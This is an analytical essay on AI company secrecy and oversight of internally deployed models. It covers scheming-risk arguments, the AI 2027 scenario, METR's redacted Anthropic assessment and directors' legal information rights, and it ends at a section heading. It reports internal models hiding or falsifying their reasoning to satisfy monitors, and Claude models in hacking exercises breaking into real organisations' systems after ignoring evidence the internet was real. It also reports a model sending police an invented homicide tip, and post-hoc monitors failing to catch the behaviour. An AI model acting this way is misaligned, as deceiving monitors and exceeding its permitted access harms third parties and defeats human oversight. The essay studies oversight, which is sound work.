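Stix and colleagues give the most detailed argument that internal deployment could defeat oversight. If each model speeds up a company's research and helps build a better successor, the leading company can pull further ahead without selling anything new. Outsiders might think it had stalled when it was advancing fastest.

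An AI company that keeps its unreleased models to a small circle could create two dangers. It might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the system could gather access and computing resources without anyone noticing. Or the system might do as it is told, and the company might gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before any government realised what was happening.

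The argument depends on how fast AI can improve AI, and on whether companies monitor their internal models less carefully than their products. Stix and colleagues thought less careful monitoring was plausible but knew of no public evidence either way. There is now a little public evidence. According to thezvi's outline, the August risk report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. However, the instance is public because Anthropic reported it.

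Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argued that secrecy would be unsafe because a small, closed group would have to work out how to control the system without criticism from most of the experts who might spot their mistakes. He also objected to the power this would give the group, which would decide what the system was for. The surveillance programme supports the safety objection, because one lawyer wrote the original opinions and his errors lasted until a successor read his work sceptically.

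The risk that openness would help less careful developers catch up is a good reason not to publish training methods. It is a weaker reason not to tell outside experts what a system can do and how the company is testing it. Sharing that information with them would largely meet Kokotajlo's first objection.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors also wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of how advanced AI might arrive. In it, a company called OpenBrain lets only a small group of staff and officials know what its best model can do, although Chinese spies have already infiltrated the company. The government sets up an Oversight Committee only after a whistleblower tells the press that the newest model appears to be working against its developers. The committee, made up of company leaders and officials, must decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, the committee keeps using it and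 comes to rely on the advice of an AI system that is deceiving it. In the other, the committee slows down and avoids disaster, but a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The fictional committee has two weaknesses that a real one could share, though a story is not evidence that any of this will happen. The committee was formed only because of a leak, so it would not exist if the workforce had been more loyal. It also has to judge a system using information that AI systems helped to produce.

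### When AI systems replace staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* observes that nobody has ever seized power alone. Soldiers, officials and engineers had to cooperate, and sometimes they refused. If AI systems can do their work and obey whoever controls them, a leader no longer needs to persuade those people. This also applies to smaller abuses inside a company. The Justice Department's lawyers could pressure President Bush in 2004 because he could not easily do without them, and OpenAI's staff could pressure its board in 2023 for the same reason.

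Replacing staff with AI models also removes people who might tell an overseer what is going on. The change has begun with junior roles. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that *n* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of disclosing it, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

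$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.02, an invented figure, the chance of a disclosure is about 33% with 20 people and 10% with five. So a manager who replaces 15 of the 20 with AI systems cuts that chance by more than two thirds, even if the remaining five are no more loyal than the other 15.

The assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong. People on the same project see the same evidence, hold shares in the same company and hear the same warnings from its lawyers. The two dozen people who spoke to Mills had similar worries at about the same time, which looks more like shared alarm than independent decisions.

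Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the project is doing something alarming. If it is, each person has a 20% chance of disclosing it, and if it isn't, nobody says anything. Each person's overall chance is still 2%, but the results are quite different:

| | 20 people know | Five people know |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disclosure if people act independently | 33% | 10% |
| Chance of a disclosure if alarm is shared | 10% | 7% |
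| The same, when the project really is alarming | 99% | 67% |

In the second row, cutting the group from 20 to five seems to make little difference. In the last row, an alarming project stays hidden from the overseer about 1% of the time when 20 people know about it and a third of the time when five do. A larger group is a better safeguard when its members are alarmed, since they mostly keep quiet about projects that don't worry them.

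Shared fear would have the opposite effect. If a company can frighten or pay everyone into silence at once, adding a twenty-first person hardly helps. Managers can also choose which five people stay, presumably ones they trust. If each of the five has a 0.5% chance of speaking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks falls from about 10% to about 2.5%. Some disclosures also need more than one person. The memo that the directors read required both Murati, who had most of the screenshots, and Sutskever, who had a seat on the board.

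The formula also treats telling a board the same as telling a spy. A security officer wants *p* as low as possible, while an overseer wants employees to speak up, but only to the right people. A confidential route to the board could make useful disclosures more likely without encouraging harmful ones.

Automation might help overseers, because an AI agent's work produces a transcript of its actions and often of its reasoning, while human colleagues settle much in conversation without leaving a record. An overseer with the right to search those transcripts could, in principle, learn more about an automated laboratory than about an ordinary one. But someone has to search the transcripts, and they have to be complete and accurate. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring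 them.

### What the secrecy protects

The strongest reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The thief needs only enough computers to run the weights, whereas a country that stole the design of the atomic bomb in 1945 still had to build factories to make plutonium. The thief can also strip out safeguards that the developer added. A developer might therefore sensibly keep its systems offline and restrict who has access to them, even if this makes its own researchers' work harder.

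Some information about an AI model is dangerous even in the hands of people who don't have its weights. When Anthropic published its October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models, it left out the names of the organisations affected, partly because they had asked for this and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A full account could have guided attackers.

Disclosure can also help rivals, who can learn which experiments are worth funding just from hearing that a method worked. If they respond by cutting corners on safety to catch up, the disclosure harms the public as well as the company.

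All of these reasons are sound, but they protect different information. Directors need to know that a model exists, what it can do, how the company is using it and what has gone wrong. None of them needs a copy of the weights, and few need the details of an attack or a training method. Secrecy and oversight conflict mainly over capability results, because a finding that worries a safety committee may also be the one a rival most wants.

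In commercial secrecy, as in military secrecy, the people who decide what is too sensitive to tell an overseer are often the people whose decisions the overseer would question. This can matter even when a manager is honest. Someone who has spent two years on a model will find it easier to imagine how a leak could hurt the company than what an oversight committee might notice.

### A secret project run by the state

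Some people think companies cannot protect such models and that the government should take over. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually run such a project, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

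A state project would have several advantages. Intelligence agencies know more about foreign spies than a start-up does. An elected president would be in charge instead of a chief executive who answers mainly to investors. The project would also have less need to rush out products to pay for its computers.

But a classified government project would also remove several ways outsiders now learn about AI. Customers would not have the models. Evaluators would need security clearances, which the project could refuse them. Employees who talk to reporters today risk lawsuits and their careers, and under secrecy laws they could also risk prison. Congress would still control the budget, but in 1944 it funded the Manhattan Project without most members knowing what the money was for.

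The Manhattan Project is also a limited model for keeping AI secret. Groves began with a few scientists and could build his factories in remote places. The knowledge behind today's models is spread across thousands of people in competing companies and several countries, and foreign governments can see large data centres by satellite. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that rivals would respond if one state tried to gain a decisive lead, and might sabotage its project. So the government might hide the work from its own legislators more successfully than from its rivals, as the US government did with the atomic bomb.

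Legislators can still oversee a secret project. After World War II, Congress set up a permanent joint committee on atomic energy and required the new civilian commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", while the weapons work stayed secret from the public. A state AI project could have such a committee from the start, but legislators would have to insist on it while the project's supporters were telling them there was no time.

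### Adding overseers to the circle

Anyone who knows a secret might reveal it, so telling overseers adds some risk of a leak. How much it adds depends on how many people already know. In the earlier example, 20 people each have an independent 2% chance of disclosing the secret. Adding five overseers with the same chance raises the risk of at least one disclosure from 33% to 40%, an increase a security officer could reasonably object to.

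If 300 employees use a model every day and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing something, the chance of at least one disclosure is 25.9%. Adding five equally careful overseers raises it to 26.3%, an increase that seems too small to justify excluding a board. If each overseer instead has a 2% chance, twenty times that of an employee, the total rises to 33%. Directors could be that much riskier, since they have other jobs and spies would take an interest in them. But the company could reduce the risk by training them and giving them a secure room to read in, as it does for employees.

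The calculation also treats all leaks as equally harmful. An overseer who has seen only a summary of test results cannot leak the weights. Stix and colleagues propose that before a company uses a powerful model internally, it should share a document describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They suggest governments might offer energy or better security in return.

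Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company briefed the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency on the model's risks and benefits while a limited group of companies tested it. So a developer can inform officials about a dangerous model without releasing it to the public. Anthropic still chose what to tell the officials, as the War Department did in Sam Rayburn's office, but the companies testing the model could see some of its abilities for themselves.

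The case for telling very few people about a model is strongest in the first weeks of a project, when few people know anything and overseers have little to decide. It weakens as the company gives the model to more staff, and once hundreds of engineers depend on it, secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out a handful of directors.

### What the developer did not know

An overseer inside the circle can learn only what someone in the company has noticed. In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly discovered things its models had done months earlier.

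On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model taking part in a hacking exercise gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but they did because of a set-up mistake that neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the exercises had noticed. One of the three cases involved an unreleased internal research model.

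The earliest of these cases dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within a day of starting to look. If a director had asked in June whether any model had broken into a real company's systems, Anthropic could honestly have answered that it knew of no case, even though the evidence was in its own files. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A board briefed in July would have received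 a sincere account that Anthropic withdrew six weeks later.

Another case came to light in the autumn. On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about a real unsolved killing in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out destructive submissions but did not forbid submitting forms.

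Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), so it did not know about the tip for the first ten weeks. It then chose to wait nine days before telling the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, though a company might well need that time to check the facts. It published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

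Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police officers found Claude's false tip in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. It had gone to spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic judged that this and the other cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

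Anthropic was already selling Haiku 4.5, so a list of unreleased models would not have alerted an overseer to this case. Outsiders could not see how the company was using the model. There is also no sign that Anthropic concealed the tip before September, since it had no finding to conceal.

Better monitoring is the obvious remedy, and most of it will have to be automatic because there are too many transcripts for staff to read. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the hacking cases, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But some that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Overseers should therefore ask what the company's monitoring has missed in tests, as well as whether it has any.

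Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had also missed a batch of transcripts. The company came across the batch in August, while gathering transcripts to show to METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of a Claude model. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

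## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the redacted evidence

In August 2026, while Anthropic was gathering those transcripts for METR, a METR team at the company was also studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The danger of a company pulling far ahead unnoticed depends largely on the size of this speedup, which outsiders cannot measure well from released products alone. METR published its findings on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

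### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the performance data covered both released and unreleased models, and that METR also saw employee surveys.

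METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on figures the company had recorded. Financial auditors also work from their client's books, but accounting rules specify what those books must contain. An AI company largely decides what to measure about its research.

Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. The split may be hard to calculate, because one experiment can serve both purposes. Still, METR lost this evidence before there was anything to redact, and the public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

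### An estimate that readers could only partly check

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, which implies that some who had seen the evidence did not.

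Readers can follow part of METR's reasoning. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

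The published scores therefore fit a modest speed-up as well as a large one. METR had other evidence to help it choose between them, but readers did not:

| Question | What METR published | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate, with index scores and ranges | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods) |
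| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty | Figures for individual stages of model training |
| Will it continue? | No obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models |

The last row probably matters most to a government deciding how soon to act, but METR could publish little to support it. Readers cannot tell whether METR looked for bottlenecks in the right places.

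METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon be able to do so. That phrase could refer to one promising experiment or a dozen, and the difference would affect how urgently an overseer should respond.

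### The right to redact and the right to disclose it

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's post without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

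Without the right to disclose redactions, METR would have left its readers in the same position as the trusting board in the ten-test example. Readers would probably have assumed that the estimate depended mainly on the index. Instead, METR was able to tell them that its judgement depended heavily on evidence they have not seen.

Readers can't tell from the redactions whether the missing evidence is reassuring or alarming, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove both kinds of detail. METR had seen the redacted material before it stated its conclusion, so the redactions did not mislead METR, but readers have to decide how far to trust its interpretation.

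Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put the evidence together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent team interprets such evidence correctly four times out of five. A reader who began with no opinion should then be 80% confident in METR's conclusion. If two more teams studied the same evidence independently and agreed, the reader's confidence should rise to about 98%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real teams share some blind spots, but readers don't get even this smaller gain when redaction keeps other teams from studying the evidence.

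METR's own security rules further limit who can see a developer's secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level it limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. An evaluator needs rules like these if it wants developers to share confidential information, but they may also prevent many of METR's own staff from checking a colleague's work on such a model.

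### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had given its own estimate of the speed-up three months earlier, in the risk report that disclosed Model 2. The report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page report, noted that Anthropic still rated the danger from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

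The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Even so, Anthropic wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

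The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for automated research, meant to prompt concern before the danger arrives. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the models were to the threshold.

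METR took one of Anthropic's leading indicators from the private version and calculated that it implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader who knew only that the speed-up was between one and two might reasonably have guessed 1.5, which would mean Anthropic made 18 months' worth of progress in a year, rather than the nearly 24 months' worth implied by 1.97.

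Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's best estimate, which was below two. But by leaving out how far that estimate was from the threshold and its doubt about which side it was on, Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than it gave METR. The concern that details could help rivals does not explain this omission very well. "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor" reveals no method, and a competitor who already knew that the speed-up was significant would gain little from it.

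This doesn't prove that Anthropic left out the doubt to reassure people. Companies often simplify documents for the public, and Anthropic disclosed worse news in the same report, which was that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. A company trying only to protect its reputation would probably have removed that first.

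METR's November estimate doesn't settle whether the August statement was wrong. Anthropic was describing how much AI sped up its research, whereas METR's factor of two is the whole increase in the rate of improvement, whatever caused it, and covers a later period. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. This is just under the threshold, but METR is uncertain enough about both numbers that the true figure could easily be above it.

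### Why earlier redactions mattered less

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. In a 2025 pilot on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR asked for further evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. METR again received the unredacted text for a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Both reviews discussed Anthropic's redactions to the public versions.

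In these cases, METR checked a document that Anthropic had written. The public could read most of the company's argument, then learn from METR whether the missing parts changed it. In the autumn assessment, METR developed its own argument from Anthropic's data, so when Anthropic removed the data, it also removed much of the argument.

A developer can also withhold evidence from a report without redacting anything. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying material.

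The survey shows why someone needs to see that material. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the small sample and how the questions were framed, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Three months later, METR went to Anthropic to measure any such speed-up.

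Redactions had little effect on the conclusions of a broader study that METR carried out in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and review private evidence about how well the companies could control them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public version. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it explicitly noted otherwise.

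The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. The four-company study examined whether AI agents inside a company could cause harm, why they might try, and whether they would have the chance. A rival gains little from learning about a weakness in another company's monitoring, though an attacker might benefit. The autumn assessment examined how quickly Anthropic was finding better ways to train models, and the best evidence on this is also what a rival would most like to have. If the subject matter does explain the difference, heavy redactions are likely whenever an evaluator studies the speed of AI research, even at a company that is open about other risks.

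### The terms for embedded evaluators

On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced its arrangement for embedded evaluators, which gives six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they also received company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their risk assessments, but it can require narrow redactions.

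Redacting a single growth rate might leave the rest of a page readable but take away the main reason to believe its conclusion. The number of words removed is therefore a poor measure of how much readers have lost. METR's statement that Anthropic removed most of its most informative evidence is more useful, because it describes how much the missing material mattered.

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. The arrangement could do that well even if the public learns very little. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

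In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The scope of an assessment may matter more than the redactions. An assessor with full access to one safety system may never see the test result that would have raised a question about another. If OpenAI refuses to widen the scope, the assessor has no finding to publish, and readers may not realise that anyone asked to look. METR set a good precedent by disclosing that Anthropic had dropped the compute check. Every assessment agreement should let the evaluator report what it asked to examine and what the company refused.

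### Rivals, scientists and public evidence

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason concerns safety as well as profit, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A detailed account of how AI was doubling Anthropic's rate of progress could help competitors double theirs, which is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast.

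Six weeks before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said it was too early for evaluators to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of these claims are too vague to verify. She argued that they should instead produce new evidence, as scientists do. If they published it, readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but not to make the right judgement on every difficult scientific question.

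Cotra gave three reasons. First, companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they currently struggle to do because public reports leave out too much practical detail. Second, scientists outside the industry, who would gain less than employees do from moving fast, could help set standards. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

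Cotra's first reason and Anthropic's defence both rely on the fact that competitors learn from what a company publishes. They can learn how to monitor a model more safely, or how to train a stronger one sooner. The redacted evidence seems to have been mostly the kind that would help competitors train stronger models, so the benefit of sharing safety methods is a weak argument for releasing it. Cotra's other two reasons apply in full. Without the evidence, outside scientists cannot test METR's estimate or tell whether METR's team did a good job.

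She accepted that no investigation could be perfectly transparent, partly because companies need to protect their intellectual property. METR's Hugging Face report had left out its prompts and code, but she thought a careful reader could still interpret its findings about as well as she could. That was not true of the November assessment, as METR more or less conceded when it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

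Anthropic and METR had options between publishing all the evidence and removing the sensitive parts for good. METR could have published some results as ratios, without the methods behind them, although a rival might learn something even from the ratios. Anthropic could have let a second evaluator read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion, or agreed to release the material after a fixed period. If the field is moving at twice its old speed, the details should also lose their commercial value sooner.

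People acted on the conclusion despite the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) sooner than before. He thought the finding fitted what the companies had been saying and the progress outsiders could observe. That is some independent support, but much of what the companies had been saying came from Anthropic. People who became more confident because METR agreed with Anthropic were relying partly on Anthropic's own data.

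### METR's independence and authority

METR takes no payment from Anthropic and is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The companies it works with do give it access and free tokens (the units developers use to charge for their models). METR uses these for its evaluations, research and engineering. In the autumn assessment it used them mostly to analyse data.

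Access probably matters more to METR than the tokens. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But any evaluator that studies secret models depends on the companies that own them for access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. METR still criticised the redactions, but outsiders can't know whether it would have criticised them more strongly if its access had not been at risk.

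People also move between evaluators and developers. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. These precautions were sensible, but they would have been harder to rely on if the team member had accepted the offer.

METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its funding is, because an evaluator afraid to offend developers would not have published the criticisms that METR has. In May 2026 it said publicly that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate, and it named a specific mistake. It also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found and published several.

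METR's lack of authority is the larger problem. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority. Carrie Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination after Wells Fargo's memo left out the number of dismissals. METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic. When Anthropic dropped the compute check, METR could object and tell the public, but it could not order the company to continue the check.

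Publicity can still punish a company, particularly one about to sell shares. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market debut ever. But the threat of publicity works poorly here, because investors may see a doubling in the speed of research as good news.

### Who was left uninformed

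METR had seen the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, so the redactions hurt others more. The gaps in METR's own knowledge came from the limits on its access and the dropped check.

The redactions didn't keep anything from Anthropic's directors either, since they applied to publication and the underlying data belonged to the company. METR's work doesn't show whether the directors and trustees read the private risk report or heard that the July models might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could disclose this without revealing any secrets.

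The public and governments without private access lost the most from the redactions. Chan and Huamani pointed out that most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. METR's report was a rare second source for outsiders, but they could not check its most important parts.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the findings were serious. She also accepted that the redactions made it hard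 for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

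Byrne is right that these are separate questions. Anthropic's reason concerns what competitors might learn, and competitors learn nothing from a committee that keeps the material secret. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it showed the evidence to METR. It might reply that politicians and their staff are more likely to leak than a small team with codenames and a written security policy, but a secure reading room would reduce that risk, as it would for directors.

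The committee would also need help understanding the evidence, because specialists who had spent eleven weeks on it were still unsure what it meant. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, so it might be able to advise. With that help, the committee could question ministers about METR's estimate without taking it on trust. Byrne gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide a confidential copy.

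## Laws and agreements that give overseers their own information

An information right is most useful when it doesn't depend on management's goodwill. Liam Byrne had to ask Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's evidence, but an Anthropic director could go to court for it. Ideally, overseers learn that a model exists even if management doesn't mention it, and someone can check that the information they receive is complete. Management also shouldn't be able to cancel the right, or to ignore it without serious consequences. No law or agreement in force in December 2026 clearly meets all of these conditions for a model that a company uses only internally.

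### A director's right to see the records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine a company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's job. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. The court can attach conditions to the inspection. Shareholders usually have to prove that their purpose is proper, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of records they can see.

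In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from a director. Jason Kalisman sat on the board of Morgans Hotel Group, and his investment firm, its largest shareholder, was in a fight with the other directors. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that a board's lawyers advise all the directors jointly, so a company can't normally keep that advice from one of them. He recognised three exceptions:

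- The directors agreed on a different arrangement beforehand.
- The board openly formed a committee with its own lawyers.
- The director and the company had become such clear opponents that the director could no longer expect its lawyers to be working for him.

None of these exceptions lets a chief executive quietly decide what a director may know. In 2020 managers at WeWork's parent company tried to withhold confidential legal material from a committee of its board, and Chancellor Andre Bouchard ruled that they couldn't do so on their own authority. A company that has to share its lawyers' advice with directors would struggle to justify withholding safety test results from them.

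A director's right to inspect records has two practical weaknesses. The director has to ask for the records, which is difficult without knowing that a model exists, although a director could request the records of all large training runs. The right also covers only what someone has written down, so an inspection would have missed the subject that Wells Fargo's Claudia Russ Anderson preferred to discuss verbally.

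The directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's main business have this right. Anthropic's trustees and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee do not sit on those boards, so they don't have it at those companies. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, and its directors in 2023 probably had a similar right, which they could have used to demand the joint safety committee's record of which GPT-4 features it had approved. There is no public sign that they did, and a formal demand would have warned Sam Altman.

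### OpenAI's promises to two states

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, relies instead on commitments that OpenAI made in October 2025, when California and Delaware agreed not to object to its restructuring. The commitments let him attend the company's board and committee meetings and get the papers and safety information that its directors regularly receive.

The memorandum with the California Attorney General also required the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to the state and must also send any material amendments. The attorney general should therefore know what the approval right covers, though the public does not.

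OpenAI can't cancel these commitments alone, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. California's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. But the chair isn't a party to the memorandum, so if management ignored him, he would probably need the nonprofit or the attorney general to enforce it.

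The nonprofit's board could presumably also replace the chair. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, only two of the nonprofit's board members, including the chair, have to stay off the company's board. The rest can sit on both, so most of the people who oversee the company for the nonprofit could also be running it as directors. Members who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer helps give.

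Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that his committee had delayed models, which is some evidence against this. But outsiders still can't tell what the committee knew about the summer's security incidents. Kolter had not commented publicly on them by September 2026, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

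The committee did gain an expert that month: Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. He also joined the nonprofit's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He probably won't need management to explain test results to him, but he still needs to be given them.

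### What California learns about internal models

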